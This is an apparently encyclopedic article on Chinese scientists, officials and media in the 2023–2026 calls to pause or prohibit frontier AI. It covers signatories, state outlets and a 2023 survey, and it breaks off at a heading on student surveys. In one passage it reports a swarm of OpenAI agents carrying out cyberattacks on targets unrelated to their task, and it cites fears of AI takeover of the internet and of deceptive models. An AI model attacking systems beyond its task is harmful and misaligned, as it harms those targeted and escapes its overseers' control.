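# Chinese scientists and institutions in calls to pause or prohibit frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

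## The calls, the people and how China debates AI policy

Calls to pause or prohibit frontier AI are public appeals to stop building general-purpose AI models more capable than any that exist, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, organised the two best-known, an open letter in March 2023 and a much shorter statement in October 2025. Some Chinese scientists signed them. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies began to call for a slowdown, and Chinese officials and newspapers responded within days.

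China matters to these appeals because its AI companies are the closest rivals of the American ones. Developers who observed a pause could lose their lead to Chinese developers who ignored it, and American opponents of a pause often make this argument. Chinese officials and scientists also discuss the danger behind the appeals. Their documents use *shikong* (失控), loss of control, for a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. But someone can fear loss of control and still want development to continue at full speed with better safeguards, so it is an open question whether the idea of a pause gained any support in China's policy debate.

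### The pause letter and the two short statements

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter is dated 22 March 2023. A week later Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and the total has since passed 31,000.

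The letter asked for less than its reputation suggests. The signatories wrote that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general. The institute added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that products already on the market could stay there and that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors". No Chinese company had a model at GPT-4's level at the time, so the pause would have affected American labs first. The institute also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, as some people feared. Its staff had written the letter with advice from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. The remaining signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign, and the institute conceded that not all of them agreed with every part.

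Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no measure, sets no deadline and is not addressed to anyone. The center said it wanted to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many shared it. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Both could sign without changing anything at their labs, which the pause letter had just asked to stop.

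The superintelligence statement of October 2025 is almost as short but far more demanding. FLI launched it on 22 October with more than 800 signatories, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). They call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Both conditions must hold, so the prohibition would remain if the public objected, even if a safety proof convinced every expert. The signatories do not say whom they are addressing, though only governments could enforce such a ban, and they do not specify who would measure consensus or public support.

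The definition of superintelligence also varies slightly between sources. The organisers' preamble, which the blogger Mowshowitz reprinted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar of "most cognitive tasks", though its online copy dates from five months after the launch. In the same release, supporters disagreed about what they had signed. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, spoke of experts wanting to ban superintelligence, while Russell said the statement was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

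### The slowdown calls of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but left open whether anyone should use those tools yet. They argued that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone.

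In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, with little human involvement. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to its task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

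His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

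Amodei distinguished this from a pause. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training, and that the idea of pausing had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reported that Altman and Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, soon said they agreed with him.

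In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and this request affected how Beijing received the essay. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry objected. Because Amodei argued for both slowing down and tighter export controls in the same essay, a hostile Chinese response to it is not necessarily a rejection of slowing down.

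The American government did not order a slowdown either. On 29 September President Trump gathered technology executives at the White House, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, let others test and audit the models, and host evaluators inside the firm. A speed limit would keep AI from doing all the work of building its successors, and the frontier as a whole would advance at a controlled pace. The speed limit comes closest to a pause, since a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Yet Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible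 and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November with the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits, revised over time, on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and said developers should show sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In a short commentary with the same title, the education technologist Downes (2026) read the proposal as a way of "saying there are no limits". That reading is harsh, because a threshold does bind a developer who cannot show safeguards. But how strictly it binds depends on who judges the safeguards, which the two principles leave open.

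### Four different requests

Reporters and commentators often treat these appeals as one. In its short article on the superintelligence statement, Nation Thailand used "halt", "pause" and "moratorium" for a sentence that contains none of those words. Treating different appeals as the same can misstate what a Chinese scientist or official has endorsed.

| Request | What stops | When work may resume | Example |
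|---|---|---|---|
| Timed pause | Training above a set level of capability | After a stated period | Pause letter |
| Prohibition with conditions | Development of one kind of system | When the conditions hold, which may be never | Superintelligence statement |
| Red line | Only what would cross the line | The line stays | A rule that no AI may copy itself without human approval |
| General warning | Nothing | Does not apply | Statement on AI Risk |

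A red line is a specified behaviour or capability that no AI system should be allowed to show, whatever the benefits. Of the requests, it is the easiest to mistake for a pause. A developer who accepts a red line may keep training ever larger models as long as none of them crosses it. Enforcement could still force a halt if regulators required proof in advance that a model would not cross the line and nobody could provide it. Without that requirement, a red line constrains a developer little until something goes wrong. The prohibition on superintelligence works somewhat like a red line at a very high level of capability, except that it includes conditions for lifting it.

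The slowdown calls of 2026 fit none of the four rows, because they would let development continue at a slower pace, with checks along the way. Someone who signed the pause letter could reject Amodei's plan as too weak, and someone who backs his plan could think a pause absurd, as Amodei does.

### Six people and the channels they use

Six Chinese figures recur in this debate. Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi), a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, won the 2000 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Xi Jinping wrote to him in 2024 to praise his work in China, a sign of political standing that few scientists have. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, became dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Zeng Yi, often listed in English as Yi Zeng, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where he works on brain-inspired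 AI and AI ethics.

Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, studies public policy and has chaired the expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up in 2019. Fu Ying served as vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain before moving to Tsinghua, where she writes about AI and international security. Gao Wen directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, and lectured the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, on AI in October 2018. Four of the six have posts at Tsinghua, so agreement among them is weaker evidence of a national consensus than it may seem from abroad.

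None of them makes policy. The Party leadership sets the direction, and ministries and agencies turn it into plans and rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI services for the public, the industry and science ministries steer development and research, and the foreign ministry states China's position abroad. Experts contribute earlier, by sitting on advisory committees, briefing leaders, helping to draft standards or publishing proposals that officials may take up. Some of this work now goes through CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that advises the government on AI safety. The Substack essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls this layer the "world of ideas", a phrase from the analyst Matt Sheehan, and says the layer plays a key role in inspiring and framing policy.

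According to the same essay, prudent experts avoid contradicting the Party's position, and a prominent one may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But where the leadership has not yet made up its mind, experts have considerable leeway, so their public statements are some guide to what they think. The essay concludes that a few may talk about AI safety to be seen as among the world's farsighted scientists, but that the talk is not mainly a show for foreigners. Most of the remarks it cites come from Chinese-language platforms, and many are speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. A speech in Chinese to a domestic audience is thus better evidence of a debate inside China than a signature on an English web page. Silence is harder to interpret, because an expert may keep quiet out of disagreement, caution or lack of interest.

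### Which outlets carry weight

State media are the other channel, and the outlets differ in authority. China publishes no official ranking of them, but the order is fairly clear from who owns each outlet and whose views it prints.

*Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, and *People's Daily*, the committee's newspaper, carry the most authority of the five outlets. Leaders publish in *Qiushi*, and an editorial in *People's Daily* is close to a statement by the Party. Xinhua, the state news agency, ranks next. It distributes official texts and announcements, so its authority depends on the item, and a report of a ministry's words carries the ministry's authority. The lowest-ranked are *Global Times*, an often polemical tabloid that belongs to *People's Daily*, and *China Daily*, which publishes in English, largely for foreigners.

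Two items from September 2026 provide different kinds of evidence. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports what a foreign ministry spokesperson told a regular briefing after the American calls, so it is direct evidence of the government's public line. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) draws on the paper's own reporting and interviews with Chinese technology analysts. It shows which arguments editors considered publishable, but a minister could easily disown it. Within each outlet, an unsigned editorial represents the position of the institution behind it, while a guest column by a professor shows only that editors found the view acceptable.

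### What would count as a foothold

An idea can be present in a country's debate to very different degrees. For the idea of pausing, four signs mark the degrees, in rising order:

1. Chinese scientists endorse a call to pause or prohibit. Signing a general warning does not qualify, and neither does support for a red line that lets development continue.
2. Authoritative outlets air the call, which means that *Qiushi*, *People's Daily* or Xinhua gives somebody room to argue for it. A news item about foreigners who want a pause is not enough.
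3. Officials adopt it. A leader, ministry or Party body would have to present stopping or prohibiting frontier development as China's own position. Saying that AI must stay under human control falls short, since every government can agree to that while building as fast as it likes.
4. A rule or company commitment would halt development. It would have to oblige a developer to stop training when a stated condition is met; a duty to register or test a model before release delays a product and leaves the research running.

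Chinese ministries sometimes prepare rules with little public debate beforehand, so officials could have considered a stopping rule even if no sympathetic articles had appeared.

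## Which Chinese scientists signed, and what their signatures show

Scientists at Chinese institutions have signed calls to pause or prohibit frontier AI, which is the first and weakest of the four signs of a foothold. Nine identifiable people on the mainland and one in Hong Kong signed the pause letter in 2023. Two far more prominent scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, signed the superintelligence statement in 2025. A partly different group signed the Statement on AI Risk, which does not call for a pause or prohibition.

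These counts go by workplace. They include anyone who listed a position in mainland China or Hong Kong, whatever their nationality, and exclude Chinese researchers who work abroad and signatories in Taiwan. The lists do not record nationality, so nobody can count the Chinese researchers abroad with much confidence. An early list for the pause letter includes more than 15 people who have Chinese names with mainland spellings and work at North American universities and research institutes, such as Hao Su of the University of California, San Diego. Some may be American or Canadian citizens, and the group's signatures are weak evidence about a debate inside China.

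### The pause letter

The best record of the early names is a copy on the blog Careersettler, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023). It has about 1,340 entries, roughly 4 percent of the signatures that the Future of Life Institute has since counted, so there may well be more Chinese signatories than the ten known ones. The copy also contains errors, so a single entry proves little without other evidence. Some people appear twice, and Elias Sundqvist is described as a retired senator with a Stanford doctorate, the same description given for the former American senator Timothy Wirth.

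There is other evidence for five of the Chinese entries. In April 2023, the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post quoted the views of the people behind them in *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. The trade magazine Communications Today reprinted a version, *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*, that included their names and posts.

Cai Hengjin, a professor at Wuhan University's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, was the most alarmed. He said some people had expected AI to take decades or even centuries to outgrow human control of events, but that "we only have a couple of years". He noted that ChatGPT had learned entirely from human language, and said people could not just pray that a stronger system would inherit only humanity's good side and keep its compassion for people. He wanted people to use the remaining time to evolve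 side by side with AI in the metaverse, a shared virtual world, and coach it to be good.

Zhang Yizhe, an associate professor at the Nanjing University of Science and Technology, signed to support what the letter said about security. He also hoped for a better system to coordinate how big companies develop large language models. He expected GPT-4 and its successors to raise productivity and cost many people their jobs. He said he did not agree with everything in the letter, but the newspaper did not report which parts he disagreed with.

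Two signatories ran start-ups. Zhao Yaxiong, a former Amazon employee and the chief executive of the software company Tricorder Observability, objected to a trend of using ChatGPT to grade research papers about chatbots. He took this to mean that people had already begun to let AI judge human work. Chen Yongli, the founder of Edgenesis, which works on connecting everyday devices to the internet, said that nobody should take ChatGPT's power lightly.

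The fifth, Alfonso Ngan, was associate dean of engineering for research at the University of Hong Kong. He talked mostly about teaching. The university planned to ask students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it worked out a position on assessment and homework. "We're not banning this forever," he said, and added that students also needed exposure to the technology.

These five worries differ, and only Cai's is mainly about AI surpassing people. In the published remarks, none of the five defends the six-month halt that the letter called for. Zhang's wish for coordination among companies comes close to the letter's proposal for shared safety protocols. Ngan's semester without ChatGPT restricts the use of an existing product, which FLI had expressly not asked for. Newspapers print only part of an interview, so the signatories may have defended a halt in remarks that editors cut. Still,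 the interviews suggest only that the five wanted more caution and found the letter a convenient way to ask for it.

The newspaper's description of them as AI experts is also an overstatement. Ngan holds a chair in materials science and engineering, according to his entry on the list, and Chen's business is connected devices.

Four more people with apparent mainland posts are on the copied list:

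- Liu Hao, a researcher at Zhejiang Lab.
- Jia Xiaoxuan, an associate professor at Tsinghua University.
- Ilya Vinnikov, who heads a molecular neurobiology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.
- Zhu Xiaohu, the founder of the Center for Safe AGI. His entry gives no location, but it mentions membership in the CCF, the abbreviation of the China Computer Federation.

None of the four seems to have given a public reason for signing.

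Zeng Yi is the ninth signatory on the mainland and the only one of the nine who was already prominent in AI policy. He is missing from the blog's copy, so he probably signed later. The evidence that he signed is a memo, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which lists him as a signatory of both the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. It has an interest in finding Chinese allies, but it would gain little from inventing a signature that anyone could look up. Zeng also took the letter seriously enough to survey Chinese opinion on it within days. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), his team's report from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, mentions that "some Chinese professionals"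 had signed.

### False names on the early list

The most senior Chinese name to appear on the pause letter, Xi Jinping's, was forged. In *FLI open letter*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a commenter copied out the entry, which listed several foreign decorations and misspelled "People's Republic". Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which relied on the Guardian's reporting, counted Xi among the people who had never agreed to the letter. Another was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly opposed it.

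The Future of Life Institute (FLI) struggled to keep fake signatures off its letter. The link spread on social media before the press embargo ended, and FLI said that some names were then added "incorrectly and maliciously". Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* quoted FLI's Anthony Aguirre confirming that signatures from Sam Altman and Bill Gates were fake. Aguirre said that FLI had removed them and tightened its checks, yet Altman's name came back after the embargo ended. FLI then stopped displaying new signatures for a while so that its staff could catch up.

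It vouched only for the names near the top, without specifying where the top ended. Ngan is 73rd on the blog's copy, and the other Chinese entries are between 380th and 529th. The newspaper's interviews with Ngan, Cai, Zhang, Zhao and Chen confirm that their signatures are real. The list is the only evidence for Liu, Jia, Vinnikov and Zhu. Their entries are probably genuine, because pranksters chose famous people and had little to gain from impersonating a laboratory researcher. Still, any count of Chinese signatures on the early list should separate these four from the confirmed five.

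### The Statement on AI Risk

The Statement on AI Risk, launched within ten weeks of the pause letter, attracted more senior people in China. TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, counted three Chinese experts among the more than 370 signatories at launch: Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi, and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua.

More signed later, and the longer list kept by the Center for AI Safety has at least eight people with posts on the mainland. Besides those three, they are Cai Hengjin; Zhang Jianyi, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute; Qin Hongwei, a research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime; Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety organisation Concordia AI; and Alvin Wang Graylin, then the China president of the Taiwanese electronics company HTC. Zhang Hongyi, a research scientist at TikTok's owner ByteDance, also signed,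 but the list omits his country, and ByteDance has offices in many countries.

The legal scholar Bryan Druzin and the philosophers Nathaniel Sharadin and Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen, all at Hong Kong universities, also signed. None of them is a computer scientist, and neither is Ngan, the only known Hong Kong signatory of the pause letter, so no Hong Kong AI researcher is known to have signed either of the 2023 appeals.

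False signatures are less of a problem here than with the pause letter. The center emails each signatory to confirm the address and warns that names may take a while to appear. This does not rule out every forgery, but it would have stopped someone from entering Xi Jinping's name and seeing it published minutes later.

The order of the names can make it seem that more Chinese scientists signed than did. On both the long list and the shorter one that the Center for AI Safety now displays, Ya-Qin Zhang is ninth, just after Bill Gates, and five of the first 19 people held posts in China. But people at Chinese institutions make up only a few percent of the several hundred names on the long list. The center apparently wanted to make Chinese support visible, which was reasonable for a statement about a global priority.

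These signatures cannot count as support for a pause. Zeng and Cai had already signed the pause letter, and the statement made a milder request. There is no sign that Ya-Qin Zhang signed the pause letter, although ten weeks later he signed the statement, which ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He may have thought a pause mistaken or unworkable, or he may never have been invited to sign, since FLI approached its first signatories directly. His 2023 signature is evidence only of concern about extinction.

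Zeng has given the clearest public explanation of that concern among the mainland signatories. MIRI records that he told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term.

### The superintelligence statement

Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang's October 2025 signatures do count as support for a prohibition, because the superintelligence statement they signed asks for one. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* named both among the initial signatories and presented them as a sign that concern was shared in China and the United States despite their rivalry.

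They are the only signatories at Chinese institutions whom news reports have clearly identified. Others may have signed, but the list is now much too long for its total to show much about any one country. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* at one point had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and FLI's count later reached 134,015. Most signatories are members of the public who signed online.

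Neither Yao nor Zhang appears to have explained his signature. The Korean report gives no reasons from either. Hardin's press release quotes more than a dozen supporters, from Yoshua Bengio to Prince Harry, but nobody at a Chinese institution, and it does not mention Yao or Zhang. It also reports a poll of Americans, so FLI seems to have written it mainly for an American audience.

Some of Yao's motives can be inferred from his other remarks. In June 2025, according to MIRI's memo, he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people and called for attention to existential risks. Someone with these concerns might want superintelligence delayed, but might equally want more research on detecting deception and no prohibition, so the signature adds evidence about his position that the speech doesn't provide. Outsiders still don't know whether Yao and Zhang read the statement as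 a ban, as FLI's president does, or as a demand for safety measures, as Stuart Russell does.

Personal ties may also have mattered. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a news item from the institute Zhang founded, he and Yao launched the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Bengio and Russell in October 2023. All four founders had discussed AI risks together for two years by the time they signed the superintelligence statement. The two Chinese signatures therefore probably reflect a view developed over time, but they are less independent of the Western ones than if Yao and Zhang had reached the same conclusion on their own.

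It is less clear whether Zeng Yi signed. MIRI's memo, which gathers Chinese statements favourable to international control of AI, lists only his two signatures from 2023. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026) contains excerpts from an interview about the statement, in which Zeng said it was better to slow down a bit and lay a foundation for safety. The article does not mention whether he had signed. Counting signatures alone could therefore miss one of the people in China most sympathetic to such calls.

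### The signatories compared

The table lists the 21 people known to have signed at least one of the three appeals. Sixteen worked on the mainland, four worked in Hong Kong, and one entry gives no location.

| Person | Institution | Base | Appeals signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua University | Mainland | Statement on AI Risk; superintelligence statement |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Mainland | Pause letter; Statement on AI Risk |
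| Cai Hengjin | Wuhan University | Mainland | Pause letter; Statement on AI Risk |
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University | Mainland | Superintelligence statement |
| Zhang Yizhe | Nanjing University of Science and Technology | Mainland | Pause letter |
| Zhao Yaxiong | Tricorder Observability | Mainland (apparently) | Pause letter |
| Chen Yongli | Edgenesis | Mainland | Pause letter |
| Liu Hao | Zhejiang Lab | Mainland | Pause letter (list only) |
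| Jia Xiaoxuan | Tsinghua University | Mainland | Pause letter (list only) |
| Ilya Vinnikov | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Mainland | Pause letter (list only) |
| Zhu Xiaohu | Center for Safe AGI | Mainland (apparently) | Pause letter (list only) |
| Zhan Xianyuan | Tsinghua University | Mainland | Statement on AI Risk |
| Zhang Jianyi | Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | Mainland | Statement on AI Risk |
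| Qin Hongwei | SenseTime | Mainland | Statement on AI Risk |
| Brian Tse | Concordia AI | Mainland | Statement on AI Risk |
| Alvin Wang Graylin | HTC | Mainland | Statement on AI Risk |
| Alfonso Ngan | University of Hong Kong | Hong Kong | Pause letter |
| Bryan Druzin | Chinese University of Hong Kong | Hong Kong | Statement on AI Risk |
| Nathaniel Sharadin | University of Hong Kong | Hong Kong | Statement on AI Risk |
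| Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen | Hong Kong Baptist University | Hong Kong | Statement on AI Risk |
| Zhang Hongyi | ByteDance | Not given | Statement on AI Risk |

Only three people signed more than one appeal, and nobody is known to have signed all three appeals. Eleven of the 21 people signed the pause letter or the superintelligence statement, or 12 counting Zeng, whose signature is known only from MIRI's memo. The other nine signed only the general warning.

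The call to pause and the call to prohibit drew signatories of very different standing. Apart from Zeng, the mainland signatories of the pause letter were university staff without a known national role and founders of small organisations. Zeng had more influence. The Singapore Conference on AI's biography *Yi ZENG* (2025) lists him as a board member of China's national committee on AI governance and as an expert on the UN's advisory body on AI.

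Yao and Zhang rank higher still. Yao is China's only Turing Award winner, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes him as one of the influential experts CnAISDA gives a formal platform. Zhang is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Their signatures on a call for prohibition make it harder to dismiss the idea in China as a fringe concern.

The signatures do not show, however, that China's leading scientists came to support a pause between 2023 and 2025. Zhang and Yao were already worried in 2023, when Zhang signed the extinction warning in May and Yao helped to start IDAIS in October. The request had also changed. The pause letter would have stopped the next round of training at the leading labs, while the superintelligence statement concerns a kind of system that nobody had built, so a scientist could sign it in 2025 without asking any Chinese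 company to halt its current work. The drop from ten known names to two is not good evidence of a trend either, because reporters in 2025 named only the famous signatories.

### Institutions behind the names, and the people missing

Each signatory gave a job title, which can make a personal opinion look official. Cai's entry on the Statement on AI Risk gives his post as deputy director of a committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, but his signature does not commit the association. Nor does Yao's signature commit CnAISDA. The Carnegie Endowment finds the CnAISDA leaders' claim of government support credible, though it calls the exact relationship unclear. A call for prohibition from the network itself would therefore be close to a semi-official position. Yao's signature alone is not, and the press identified him by his professorship.

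No head of a leading Chinese AI developer is among the known signatories. Their absence is most telling for the Statement on AI Risk, because the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, and their Chinese counterparts would have risked just as little by signing. The most senior known signatory from a Chinese AI company was Qin, a research director. Ya-Qin Zhang had run Baidu, but he signed as an academic. At least one Chinese executive, the founder of the internet security company Qihoo 360, publicly shrugged off the pause letter, according to a South China Morning Post headline from the time. The others may have disagreed with the calls, or they may have seen no benefit in joining an American campaign.

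Serving mainland officials are also absent, apart from Xi, whose signature was forged. Officials elsewhere signed the Statement on AI Risk, including US congressman Ted Lieu and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. But a Chinese official who signed a foreign petition would appear to be making policy without the Party's approval, so the officials' absence is weak evidence of what they privately think. Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Gao Wen, who advise or have served the government, are not among the known signatories either.

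Language probably kept other people from signing. FLI offered the pause letter in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese as well as English, but its page lists no Chinese version. Scientists who read English and followed American debates were the most likely to come across it, and they are a small and unusual part of China's AI community. The list of Chinese names would therefore probably have been short even if many more researchers had agreed with the letter.

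## What Chinese respondents said about a pause in a 2023 survey

A Chinese survey from the week the pause letter was released gives a rough idea of how common support for a pause was, which lists of signatures cannot show. About a third of its 566 respondents supported a six-month pause, slightly fewer opposed one, and most of the rest doubted that it would work. Nine in ten wanted mandatory rules for large AI models. In 2024, students at two elite universities leaned against a pause. No survey of people in China from 2025 or 2026 appears to have included a question about one.

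### The answers on pausing

Zeng Yi ran the 2023 survey with his colleagues Sun Kang, Lu Enmeng and Zhao Feifei at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. They put an anonymous questionnaire online, and by 4 April, six days after the letter came out, people from most of China's provinces had answered it. The respondents were unusually familiar with large AI models. About 92 percent had heard of them before the survey, and 85 percent had at least tried a product based on one.

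The team published percentages, which convert neatly into people:

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all large-model research for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| Not accounted for | 6.9% | 39 |

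The write-up contains no explanation for the last 39 people. They may have been undecided, or may have skipped the question.

The first two groups add up to 187 supporters, 14 more than the opponents. The 32 people in the second group wanted more than the pause proposed in the letter. The 167 doubters are harder to classify, because some may have wanted a longer or better enforced pause, while others may have thought the idea pointless. If they count as unpersuaded, 340 people, or 60 percent, did not support the proposal, and the result looks less favourable to a pause than the nearly even split between supporters and opponents suggests.

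### Reasons on each side

Supporters of a pause worried that nobody could explain how models such as GPT-4 reach their answers, and that people might misuse the models or lose control of them. Some feared unemployment, and others feared that AI would become conscious, enslave people or destroy the world. Another group argued that AI was developing too fast for regulators, who had no effective methods yet. The write-up reports that 0.15 percent of participants considered large models dangerous as a tool of competition between nations. That figure must be wrong or have a different base, because 0.15 percent of 566 is less than one person.

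Zeng's team grouped the opponents' reasons with those of the doubters. Some of these respondents expected large models to do more good than harm. Some accepted that the models posed problems but thought society should deal with them as development continued. Others considered a real halt impossible, and one commented that "calling for a pause is just a show". Some thought that large models were overrated and that the state should not favour them in its investments.

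Respondents could reject a pause because they thought AI was too valuable to stop or because they thought it was too weak to fear. Only the first reason implies enthusiasm for the race to build stronger models.

### The demand for mandatory rules

The respondents agreed far more on whether an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large AI model used in social services. In total, 514 people (90.81 percent) supported this requirement, including 143 (82.66 percent) of the 173 who opposed a pause.

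Zeng's team concluded that these opponents saw such a framework as the key to solving the problem. The survey question is too vague to support that conclusion. It does not specify what the framework would contain, who would enforce it or how much it would burden developers, and few people object to safety rules in the abstract. It also concerns models in use, so a company could comply fully and still train a stronger model.

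About 84 percent of respondents also expected the continued development and use of large models to benefit them personally, and 86 percent expected it to benefit society.

### Differences between fields, and a confusing percentage

People who worked on large models were the most opposed to a pause, but more than 27 percent of them still supported one in some form. The same was true of other AI researchers. Respondents in psychology, health, biology, the humanities and the social sciences were more supportive than those in AI and computer science.

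The survey write-up gives 45.71 percent in one passage as the share of the pause's opponents who worked on large models, and in another as the share of large-model workers who opposed the pause. Both can be correct only if the survey had equal numbers of opponents and large-model workers.

The 45.71 percent figure works as the share of large-model workers who opposed the pause, but not as the share of opponents who were large-model workers. There were 173 opponents, of whom 79 would be 45.66 percent and 80 would be 46.24 percent. In a group of 70 large-model workers, 32 opponents would make 45.71 percent, and 57 supporters of a mandatory framework would make the reported 81.43 percent. A group of 140 would fit both figures equally well, but no group smaller than 70 would. If the group had 70 people, large-model workers made up 18 percent of the pause's opponents, and most of the opposition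 came from people with less of a professional stake in the answer.

Some of the other groups were probably tiny. In psychology and cognitive science, every respondent supported a mandatory framework and 23.52 percent expected a negative effect on society, which matches 4 people out of 17, rounded down. In health, biology and neuroscience, 15.38 percent expected to be affected negatively themselves, which matches 2 out of 13. Differences between groups this small may be due to chance.

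### How far to trust the sample

The survey's results cannot be generalized to Chinese people, or even to Chinese AI researchers. Anyone who came across the questionnaire could answer it, and the team did not describe how it recruited people. The team also seems not to have weighted the answers to match a wider population, since the main percentages correspond to whole numbers of respondents. Even in a random sample of this size, each figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is more than the gap between supporters and opponents.

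Zeng, who organised the survey, was not neutral on the question, as he had signed the pause letter himself. MIRI's memo reports his signature, and he discussed his reasons for signing in an interview by Shen Qiusha (沈湫莎, 2023) for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*. He said companies were all rushing into large models while few of them talked about guarding against the risks. He considered a six-month pause necessary, but too short to think the risks through and prevent them. No other Chinese signatory is known to have defended a halt as clearly.

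Zeng's views could have influenced who answered, because people who follow an AI ethics institute probably worry about AI more than most. If so, support in the general population was below a third. But a heated subject also attracts people who want to object, and nobody can tell which effect was larger. Zeng does not seem to have been trying to produce a majority for his own position, since he published a survey in which most respondents did not share it.

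Americans seemed much keener on a pause. When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults on 3 April 2023 about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", 69 percent supported it and 13 percent opposed it. But differences between the surveys make the comparison unfair. YouGov first told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause and feared profound risks to society, which probably raised support. It also did not let them answer that a pause would not work, an option that nearly three in ten respondents chose in the Chinese survey.

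### Students at two elite universities in 2024

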